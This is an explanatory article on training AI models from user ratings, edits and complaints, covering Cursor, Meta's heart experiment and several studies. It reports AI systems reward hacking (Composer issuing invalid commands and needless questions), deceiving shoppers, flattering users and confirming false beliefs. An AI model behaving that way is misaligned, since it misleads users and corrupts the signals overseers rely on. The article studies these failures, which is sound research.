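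The rating rate is the weakest part of this estimate. To give a heart on Meta AI, users have to hold a finger on the message and pick the emoji, while a thumbs button may be easier to reach. If users rated one answer in 200, the yield would be five times as high. Implicit signals are much more common, because nearly every conversation contains some sign of how it went.

### What the ratings are worth after allowing for noise

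The $91 million is the cost of buying the same number of labels from experts. The users' ratings would be worth that much only if a user's tap were as reliable as a label that takes an expert 15 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that a user's rating is right 55 percent of the time and an expert's 80 percent. Real accuracy varies with the question.

Of 100 such user ratings, 55 are right and 45 are wrong. The wrong ones cancel 45 of the right ones, which leaves a net 10 in the right direction. A hundred expert labels leave a net 60. More generally, if each label is right with probability $p$, then $n$ labels leave a net $n(2p-1)$, while chance moves the total up or down by roughly $\sqrt{n}$. The strength of the signal relative to chance is therefore:

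$$\frac{n(2p-1)}{\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,(2p-1)$$

To keep this strength constant, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $1/(2p-1)^2$, so the worth of a single label is proportional to $(2p-1)^2$. The number of user ratings that equal one expert label is:

$$\left(\frac{2 \times 0.80 - 1}{2 \times 0.55 - 1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.1}\right)^2 = 36$$

This rule of thumb ignores the fact that the total varies somewhat less by chance when labels are more accurate. Accounting for that raises the number from 36 to about 56. The table uses the simple rule and an estimate of 2.6 million ChatGPT ratings a day.

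| Share of user ratings that are right | Ratings equal to one expert label | Expert labels' worth per day | Price of those labels at $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 9 | 292,000 | $10.2 million |
| 55 percent | 36 | 73,000 | $2.6 million |
| 51 percent | 900 | 2,900 | $102,000 |
| 50 percent | No number is enough | 0 | $0 |

Even at 55 percent accuracy, a day of ratings would be worth millions of dollars. Raising accuracy to 60 percent, for instance by filtering out careless raters, does as much good as collecting four times as many ratings. A drop from 55 to 51 percent removes 96 percent of the value.

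The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that users have no shared bias. If one person rates 20 answers in the same bad mood, those ratings carry less information than 20 from different people. If most users prefer the more flattering of two answers, more ratings only make the reward model more confident in the wrong choice.

### A billion users or a hundred thousand

Fixed costs and noise both favor large products. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year on the engineers, data pipelines and training runs for user feedback. Suppose also that its users each send 26 messages a week, as ChatGPT's did in 2025, and rate one answer in a thousand with 55 percent accuracy.

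| Weekly users | Ratings per day | Cost per rating | Cost of the equivalent of one expert label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.7 million | $0.004 | $0.13 |
| 10 million | 37,000 | $0.37 | $13 |
| 1 million | 3,700 | $3.70 | $134 |
| 100,000 | 370 | $37 | $1,340 |

On these assumptions, user ratings become cheaper than expert labels at $35 each once the product has about 3.8 million weekly users. For a developer that spends only $1 million a year, the threshold is just under 800,000. The largest companies surely spend more than $5 million, but a developer with a billion users could spend $500 million a year and still pay only $13 for the equivalent of an expert label.

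The smaller developer also has to wait longer for ratings. With its 2025 traffic, ChatGPT could have collected 100,000 ratings, as many as the hearts in Meta's training data, in under an hour. A product with 100,000 users would need about nine months, and by then its developer would probably have replaced the model that wrote the answers. To test three models on a million prompts each, as Meta did, OpenAI would need about 0.1 percent of one day's ChatGPT messages, while the smaller developer would have to include all its users for more than a week.

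A small developer can still read complaints one by one and fix the problems they reveal. It can also train on user behavior if almost every use of its product produces a signal. Cursor's code suggestions produce this kind of signal, and they handle over 400 million requests a day.

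## Which real tasks user feedback covers

Users know what they wanted from a request, which a hired expert has to guess. They also know things they left out of the prompt, such as which software their company uses or what they have already tried. This knowledge is the strongest argument for training on user feedback, and it applies even to tasks the developer never thought of.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, where the model can read files and run commands as it would on a programmer's computer. Jackson and colleagues argue that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person who directs the work. Simulated users behave differently from real ones, and training on real use avoids this mismatch.

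The variety of real requests is a weaker argument for user feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much requests differ in meaning within three datasets. Requests from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, scored 0.865. HelpSteer2, the predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, scored 0.848, and an early Anthropic dataset scored 0.751. A careful buyer of labels can apparently nearly match the variety of real use, so users' main advantage is what they know about their own requests.

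### Code suggestions in Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab, the model that suggests code while a programmer types, makes user feedback easy to collect. The programmer usually knows what they were about to write, so they can check a suggestion in a second and either press Tab to accept it or keep typing. The model runs whenever they type a character or move the cursor, so these reactions are plentiful.

Wrong suggestions break a programmer's concentration, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for this. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15 percent, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model to make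 fewer bad suggestions.

Its training method is called a policy gradient. The model chooses suggestions with some randomness, and each one earns a reward that depends on the programmer's reaction. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ makes suggestion $a$ when the code is in state $s$, and let $R$ be the reward. To raise the average reward $J$, the algorithm changes the parameters in this direction:

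$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

The method makes a suggestion more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over suggestions from the current model only, so the method needs on-policy data.

The size of the rewards determines how cautious the model becomes. If an accepted suggestion earns $g$ and a rejected one costs $c$, showing a suggestion beats showing nothing when its chance of acceptance $p$ is high enough:

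$$p > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

With Cursor's example values, the model should show a suggestion only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25 percent. With a reward of 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and a penalty of 0.4 for a rejected one, the threshold would be 40 percent.

Cursor reported that its new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If they had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept 253 of 790 from the new one for the same work, and rejections would fall from 750 to 537. The feedback mainly taught the model to interrupt less. Cursor's figures don't measure whether the accepted code worked any better.

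### Larger edits in Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a written request. A programmer can't judge all of this work with one keystroke, so Cursor looks at what happens next, such as whether the edit stays in the code and whether the user complains.

Cursor produces a new version as often as every five hours and releases each one only if tests find no significant decline. One of these tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from the company's own engineers. Cursor says CursorBench matches developers' real results better than public benchmarks do.

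The company reported that programmers kept 2.28 percent more of Composer 1.5's edits and that its response delay fell by 10.3 percent. It gave no starting levels or margins of error for these gains. If programmers had previously kept 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82.

Composer avoided bad scores without doing the job by issuing invalid commands or asking needless clarifying questions. Cursor stopped the first of these reward hacks by counting attempts with invalid commands as failures.

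Tab can also avoid a penalty by suggesting nothing, which is often what the programmer wants. But someone who asks for an edit and gets an unnecessary question has to spend time answering it. Penalizing every question would also have discouraged useful ones, such as those about ambiguous requests. Cursor instead changed the reward to try to keep the share of responses with edits stable.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught among real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. They expect people who need the work done to object, so that each hack becomes a bug report. This is plausible for hacks that disrupt users' work. However, Cursor's staff discovered the excess questions by monitoring the model's behavior, and code that looks right but fails months later might not lead to a useful report.

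SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The product is now called Grok Build, Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 30 in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

### The dispute over complaints in conversation

Most conversations with an assistant don't produce an edit that a developer can track, but users often send another message. When Jin and colleagues had a model sort the user messages in WildChat, 26.5 percent tried the same request again and included feedback, while only 1.25 percent were praise. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from these messages.

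Liu and colleagues took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements for each, one using the complaint and one using only the original request. A reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher in only 48 percent of cases when it was given the complaint too, and in 19 percent when it was given just the original request.

They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on different sets of new answers. The table gives the results for requests from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex ones. GPT-4 scored the answers to both, and higher scores are better.

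| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training with the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, but both models did better on WildBench without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely.

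Some of the noise probably came from GPT-4o-mini, the model that looked for feedback. In the conversations that the researchers had labeled message by message, it found only 36 percent of the feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that complaints are more useful than these results suggest and that AI judges are biased against them. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions and had a model plant errors in them, so that they knew what was wrong with each answer. One planted error makes a database command delete every account instead of just the inactive ones. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the flawed answers with and without a complaint. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

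The last column of the table covers only the cases in which the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other revision did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between the two revisions in each case without seeing the complaint.

| Problem and model | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
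| Planted error, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaint, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaint, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Even vague complaints helped. Told only that something was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash fixed about 90 percent of the planted errors.

The judge's failures seem to have two causes. One is that a model has trouble recognizing a fix for an error it couldn't have found itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer in 88 percent of cases where it could fix the same error unaided, but in only 72 percent where it had needed the complaint. The other cause is style. Revisions made without a complaint contained more changes to things like formatting, and the judge tended to prefer them. A developer that uses an AI judge to test whether complaints are useful could therefore wrongly conclude that they aren't.

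The results for real complaints are much less certain than those for planted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro also decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, this time with access to the complaint. Its agreement with human decisions, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for 63 real cases. Some of the fixes that the judge seemed to miss may therefore not have been fixes. The judge could also declare a tie, so the other 66 percent of its verdicts in the third row were not all for the worse answer. The human checkers also couldn't rule out that the revisions had introduced new errors. The 55 percent for planted errors is more reliable, but even there the judge failed to pick the better answer nearly half the time.

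Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only whether a complaint helps a model repair the answer it was about. They did not train a model on the repairs. Liu and colleagues did, and measured whether the model then answered other people's requests better. An AI judge scored those answers too, so the results may be somewhat biased. But the WildBench requests were new, with no earlier complaint for the judge to overlook, so the judge's bias alone is unlikely to explain the drop in Mistral's score from 51.7 to 31.8.

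Other training experiments have had more success. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had the model Llama 3.1 8B revise answers in light of users' complaints and trained it to prefer the revisions. Its win rate against ChatGPT's original answers, as judged by OpenAI's o3, rose from 32.5 to 52.0 percent. Training on revisions made without the complaints still raised the win rate to 46.3 percent, so about 70 percent of the gain did not depend on what users had said. Ten human judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original Llama's in 72.6 percent of cases.

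These gains depended on filtering out revisions that a reward model scored lower than the original answer. In a separate comparison, the improvement was 23.4 points with this filter and 2.5 points without it. If the reward model misses the same fixes that an AI judge misses, the filter will discard some of the most useful complaints. The team had also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the conversations with Llama's, so the users had complained about different answers.

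*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports smaller gains, but some are on tests that need no AI judge. After training on 14,000 conversations, Qwen3-8B rose from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions, and from 62.5 to 63.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved on IFEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding questions. The researchers suspect that weaker models are less able to use a complaint. They also warn that users could gradually steer a model toward unsafe behavior, because the method can't distinguish honest complaints from manipulative ones.

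### Why a kept edit says more than a thumbs-up

A programmer who keeps a bad edit will often have to repair it later, because the program crashes or a colleague rejects the change. Someone who asks whether to refinance a mortgage can tap thumbs-up right after reading a clear answer, long before they know whether the advice was good.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 80 percent of answers are good and that users approve 95 percent of the good ones. Programmers keep 30 percent of bad edits, whereas people who ask for advice give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of bad answers. If $q$ is the share of good answers, and $k_g$ and $k_b$ are the approval rates for good and bad ones, then:

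$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{q\,k_g}{q\,k_g + (1-q)\,k_b}$$

| Signal | Bad answers that users approve | Approved answers that are good | Rejected answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code edit kept or removed | 30% | 93% | 78% |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on advice | 80% | 83% | 50% |

Before any feedback, the developer could assume that an answer had an 80 percent chance of being good. If a user gives advice a thumbs-up, that chance rises only to 83 percent, but if the user keeps an edit, it rises to 93 percent. These rates are invented, but any approval is informative only if users would have rejected a bad answer.

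Programmers who correct a suggested edit also supply the right answer. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such corrections to train a code-suggestion model at the Chinese technology company Tencent. For each suggestion, their system records the code just before and just after the cursor. The programmer can accept the suggestion, change it or write something else, and once they move on, the code between those two passages is the version they settled on. Another model trims it to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. The team then trains the suggestion model to produce that code from the start.

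Over five months, the acceptance rate at Tencent's cloud business rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Among outside users it was 37.6 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for a model trained without this data, so the improvement wasn't limited to the habits of one company's programmers. The main training set had 50,000 examples, although the tool receives about 2.7 million requests a day from Tencent's developers alone. But acceptance is an imperfect measure here too, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a programmer settles on may be a quick hack.

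A developer can reduce this problem by waiting to see whether the code is kept. Cursor's *continually improving agent harness* describes Keep Rate, the share of an agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. But waiting helps only if somebody reads or runs the code in the meantime. If programmers stopped checking and kept 80 percent of bad edits, a kept edit would be no more informative than the thumbs-up in the table. This could become a problem as agents write more code than people want to review.

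### Mistakes that users cannot see

The faulty database command in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' example looks fine to someone who doesn't know the language, but they would discover the error soon after running it. Someone who receives a slightly wrong explanation of their rights as a tenant may never learn that it was wrong.

When users miss errors, their ratings make good and bad models look more alike. Suppose one version of an assistant is wrong in 10 percent of its answers and another in 20 percent, and users reject an answer only if they notice an error. If they notice every error, the approval rates are 90 and 80 percent. If they notice one in four, the rates are 97.5 and 95 percent, and the developer needs between four and five times as many ratings to detect the difference. If they notice none, both rates are 100 percent, and the developer can't detect the difference from any number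 of ratings.

Research on simulated users can hide how hard it can be for real users to spot errors. Jin and colleagues raised Llama's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent by training it on complaints about wrong steps in mathematical solutions. They wrote the complaints themselves, using a dataset in which human annotators had already marked the errors. A student who needed help with one of these problems might not have found the wrong step.

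Developers can use feedback for what users know and measure correctness another way. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, trained a model to find bugs in recent code changes. Users can't easily tell which bugs such a model has missed, so the team rewarded it for finding bugs that programmers had later discovered and fixed in real projects. Usage data determined only a penalty for slowness, based on how long people testing an early version waited before switching to something else. The testers' comments also led the team to give more weight to avoiding false alarms, after early versions flagged too many harmless changes.

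### Results that arrive after the feedback

User feedback on an edit suggested by Composer, Cursor's coding model, usually arrives within an hour. If a flaw in the edit takes 30 days to appear, Cursor could have released 144 newer versions of the model by then at its fastest pace. Cursor could still learn from the flaw, but the feedback would no longer be on-policy, because it would be about an older version than the one being trained.

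*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a finding that project maintainers accepted 83.8 percent of 567 sets of changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers still considered it an open question whether code quality suffers over months as a team relies on such tools. Early approval may therefore miss a gradual decline.

Longer tasks may make user feedback clearer but harder to use. Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond less often to agents that work for hours, but to judge a complete result when they do. Dong and colleagues point out that when a task lasts days or weeks, it is hard to tell which of the agent's suggestions contributed to the outcome.

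Outside programming, the company that develops the assistant often never learns how its help turned out. A person who prepares a tax return with an assistant may hear from the tax office a year later, when they have little reason to reopen the conversation and change their rating. Someone who follows poor advice about a job interview may not learn why they didn't get the job.

### Rare tasks and silent users

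Even the largest assistants collect few ratings on rare subjects. Suppose that one message in 100,000 is from a transplant patient asking which medicines are safe to combine. At its June 2025 traffic, ChatGPT would receive about 26,000 such messages a day. If users rated one answer in a thousand, it would collect about 9,600 ratings a year. If 55 percent of those ratings were accurate, they would be as useful as about 270 expert labels, which would cost a developer roughly $9,300. Under the same assumptions, an assistant with 10 million weekly users would collect about 135 ratings a year, as useful as fewer than four expert labels.

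The actual value is probably lower still, because few patients can check an answer about drug interactions. Users can give feedback on a dangerous mistake only after somebody has received the bad advice, whereas a hired pharmacist can find the mistake before release. User feedback also has a gap in professional tasks, because many developers exclude business customers' conversations from training by default.

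Many people leave no usable feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* started with about 20,000 conversations but could not use around 6,000 of them, because they ended after a single answer and the method needs a follow-up message. Presumably some of those users had what they needed and others gave up.

Jin and colleagues tried to cover requests without follow-ups by having a model summarize each user's preferences from earlier conversations. A reward model then used the summary to choose the best and worst of 64 answers. This worked about as well as training on complaints, winning 51.3 percent of comparisons. But the choices depend on preferences that a model inferred, and new users have no earlier conversations to summarize.

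Who gives the feedback also matters. Jin and colleagues found that a model trained on conversations with 1,268 people did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from ten people. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 60 percent preferred expert-level answers and 24 percent preferred answers that a beginner could follow. If beginners leave after a confusing answer while experts stay and ask for more detail, training on their feedback will make the answers even harder for beginners to follow.

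## Why user ratings favor answers that please at once

User ratings can mislead a developer even on subjects where they are plentiful, because collecting more of them doesn't reduce their bias toward answers that are pleasant to read. The bias arises because users mostly rate an answer before they have acted on it, they are the people it praised, corrected or refused, and the few who rate are unlike the rest.

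### Rating before the result is known

If a store's chatbot wrongly tells a shopper who needs an 8K television that a set has that resolution, the shopper leaves satisfied and discovers the mistake after delivery. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of conversation by training two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, to advise shoppers. One learned from judgments made at the end of the conversation, and the other from judgments made after the shopper had seen whether the purchase met their needs. A larger model played the shoppers during training.

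The researchers then had 200 people question one version or the other. Participants had to rely on the chatbot to learn the products' hidden features. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The researchers scored benefit as −1 for buying an unsuitable item, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

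| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer with only the first ratings would think the two chatbots were equally good, although one left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a shopper's first rating and the benefit they got. Shoppers couldn't look up the features elsewhere, which made deception easy, so the gap is probably smaller in most real use. But the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 occurred when the same people rated the same conversations again with more information.

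Real ratings show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for conversations with Claude that could lead people to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that didn't reflect their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that a coordinated group was stalking them. In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages word for word, over dozens of exchanges.

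The researchers had a model classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The share was well below average when users had already acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgments in ways they often regretted. Some, for instance, had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say it hadn't sounded like them.

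These findings are correlations. A thumbs rating in this data applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious Claude. People who get long, personal help may simply be more grateful. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences between subjects such as coding and relationship advice can't explain it. Severe cases are also rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

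### Judging an answer about oneself

A user who asks whether they treated their sister badly has a personal interest in the answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects people's opinion of an assistant in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite, according to a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

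People who met the approving version rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25 percent more convinced they had been in the right, and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery, since they described the approving version as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one.

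The approving version was rated 0.46 points higher in quality than the disapproving one on a seven-point scale. Based on the margin of error, individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points around their average. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random rating of the approving version would be higher than a random rating of the disapproving one about 59 percent of the time. Even though this preference is modest, a reward model trained on enough such ratings would learn it reliably.

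The experiment compared approval with blame, so a tactful answer that considered both sides might have been rated as highly as the approving one. Also, nobody could check who had been right in these quarrels, and some people may have had good reason to mark down an assistant that blamed them. Two other experiments partly answer this objection by having 1,605 people imagine themselves as someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel. They still rated the approving answer higher for quality, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after reading a critical answer, compared with 50 percent after an approving one.

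Refusals cause the same problem. A user who asks how to get around a pharmacy's limit on a medicine is unlikely to reward an assistant for declining, even if declining was right. This is why Meta's heart classifier penalized justified refusals.

### Who leaves a rating

When one message in a thousand gets a heart, developers learn little from the other 999 about what people wanted. Han and colleagues observed that hearts on Meta AI cluster in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing. A small share of messages can therefore supply most of the hearts. In a hypothetical million messages, 150,000 might belong to emotional conversations. If 0.4 percent of those got a heart, compared with 0.05 percent of the rest, emotional conversations would supply 600 hearts and all others 425. A classifier trained on these hearts would learn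 what people like mainly from emotional conversations, but the developer would also apply it to unemotional requests, such as questions about spreadsheets.

A developer can correct for topic by giving more weight to hearts from practical conversations, but it can't correct for the missing views of people who never rate anything. The mix of ratings can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models make fewer plain mistakes, complaints about mistakes may become rarer, and emotionally charged conversations may make up more of the ratings.

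### Why a million ratings can lose to a few thousand labels

The earlier comparison of user ratings with expert labels treated a wrong rating as random noise, which other ratings cancel. A shared preference for flattery doesn't cancel. When a developer averages $n$ independent judgments to estimate how good something is, the expected squared error has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

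The variance is the spread of individual judgments, and its effect shrinks as $n$ grows. The bias, which doesn't depend on $n$, is the gap between the average judgment and the truth the developer wants to know.

Suppose a developer has two versions of an assistant that gives relationship advice, a candid one that tells people when they are in the wrong and a soothing one that reassures them. After seeing how the advice turned out, 55 percent of users would prefer the candid version, but only 45 percent prefer it right after reading. Ratings collected right after reading therefore have a bias of 10 percentage points, or 0.10. Because the two versions are nearly equally popular, the variance of a single rating is about 0.25.

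With a million user ratings, the mean squared error is $0.10^2 + 0.25/1{,}000{,}000$, or about 0.01, and its square root gives a typical error of 10 percentage points. With 3,000 sound, unbiased expert labels, the mean squared error is $0.25/3{,}000$, and the typical error is 0.9 points. The table shows some variations.

| Judgments | Bias | Typical random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
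| 1,000 user ratings | 10 points | 1.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 1,000,000 user ratings | 10 points | 0.05 points | 10.0 points |
| 3,000 expert labels | None | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 3,000 expert labels | 2 points | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000,000 user ratings | 0.5 points | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |

Going from a thousand ratings to a million reduces the error by almost nothing, but it makes the developer practically certain of the wrong conclusion. With only a thousand, the developer might still suspect that the soothing version's lead was partly luck. Twenty-five unbiased labels, which would cost about $875 at $35 each, would have the same typical error as the million ratings.

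The last row shows that if users' bias is below about 0.9 points, a million ratings give a more accurate estimate than 3,000 perfect expert labels, which would cost about $105,000. A programmer judging a one-line code suggestion may well be that unbiased. Experts also have biases, including a preference for long and confident answers, and experts who shared the users' 10-point bias would be no better than users. Bias matters less when a developer compares two equally flattering versions, since it raises both scores by the same amount.

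Training makes bias more harmful than it is in a single comparison, because the model can change its behavior to exploit it. Let $f$ be the amount of flattery in an answer. Suppose a little flattery does almost no harm but a lot does serious harm, so that it lowers an answer's quality by $kf^2/2$, where $k$ sets how fast the harm grows. If biased ratings add a bonus of $bf$ to the reward, the reward is highest where the bonus from slightly more flattery equals the harm it does:

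$$b = kf, \qquad f = \frac{b}{k}, \qquad \text{lost quality} = \frac{kf^2}{2} = \frac{b^2}{2k}$$

Doubling the bias in user ratings doubles the flattery and quadruples the loss of quality. Neither effect depends on the number of ratings, so more data would only help training find the same level of flattery more precisely.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues tested the effect of adding such a reward to a live product. They started with Llama 3 70B and three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They made three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three versions.

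| Result | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | None | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

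The 28 percent gain in hearts is statistically significant, with a margin of error from about 19 to 37 percent. Hearts rose from 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. The other 998,720 messages got no heart, and the experiment can't show whether the people who received them liked the new version better or worse.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would turn the 16 percent into 2 percent but leave the gaps between scores unchanged, so the gaps are more informative. At the higher weight, the gap in the helpfulness model's scores is 0.25, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that the original version's answer would be preferred about 56 percent of the time. At the lower weight of 0.1, the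 figure is 52 percent.

The heart reward mainly changed the chatbot's tone. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. When a user thanked the chatbot, the original version wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a version trained for hearts wished them a blessed day filled with joy, love and positivity. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

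Given one message with a heart and one without, the heart classifier scored the one with the heart higher 85 percent of the time. But the team found that it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight began to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Even the version with the lower weight replied to one greeting by saying it had been nice to chat.

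These farewells probably account for few of the extra hearts. At the highest weight, the model wrote about 20,800 more messages with "bye" per million. If each was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they added about 21 hearts, or 7 percent of the gain of 280. The cheerful tone presumably accounts for most of the rest. The model picked up this irritating habit because the classifier had learned to associate farewells with hearts.

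### Ratings, continuation and retention as targets

Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to come back. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts went with 8 percent higher odds of retention, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. But these are correlations, and they concern far larger differences than the experiment produced. The 28 percent gain raised hearts by only 0.028 percentage points. If the share counts hearts per message, and if hearts caused people to return, that gain would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02 percent, which would move a retention rate of 20 percent to 20.003 percent.

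The reward for hearts may have worked against other signs of engagement. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and Han and colleagues saw that they generally tended to close the conversation. A developer that rewarded continuation would have trained the model to end on questions, since that is the easiest way to get another message. Production signals can therefore conflict, and a developer has to decide which one to use as the measure of a good answer. The table gives likely outcomes for five kinds of answer.

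| Answer | Rating | Continuation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem in one reply | Often none | Low | Good, if the user has another problem later |
| Cheerful farewell | High | Low | Probably little effect |
| Warm reply that ends with a personal question | High | High | High, perhaps from attachment |
| Justified correction or refusal | Low | High if the user argues, otherwise low | May fall at first |
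| Confident mistake that the user discovers a week later | High | Low | May fall, with no link to the answer |

Retention seems the best of these targets because it is measured after users have had time to see the consequences of an answer. An assistant that keeps giving bad tax advice should eventually lose users. But people also return to things that do them no good. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less eager to form a relationship. The eager versions joked, expressed emotions, talked about themselves and showed interest in the user, while the reserved ones were formal and impersonal.

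In the first session, people rated the eager versions 11 points more engaging on a scale of 100. By the twentieth session, that lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired somewhat of the eager versions and warmed to the reserved ones. Ratings from the first day would have overstated the eager versions' long-term lead almost threefold.

People who talked to the eager versions showed more attachment. They were sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and the difference grew from week to week. By the end, they were more inclined to seek AI companionship. Yet four weeks with an eager chatbot made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talk to an eager chatbot instead of a reserved one,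 one more will develop this pattern.

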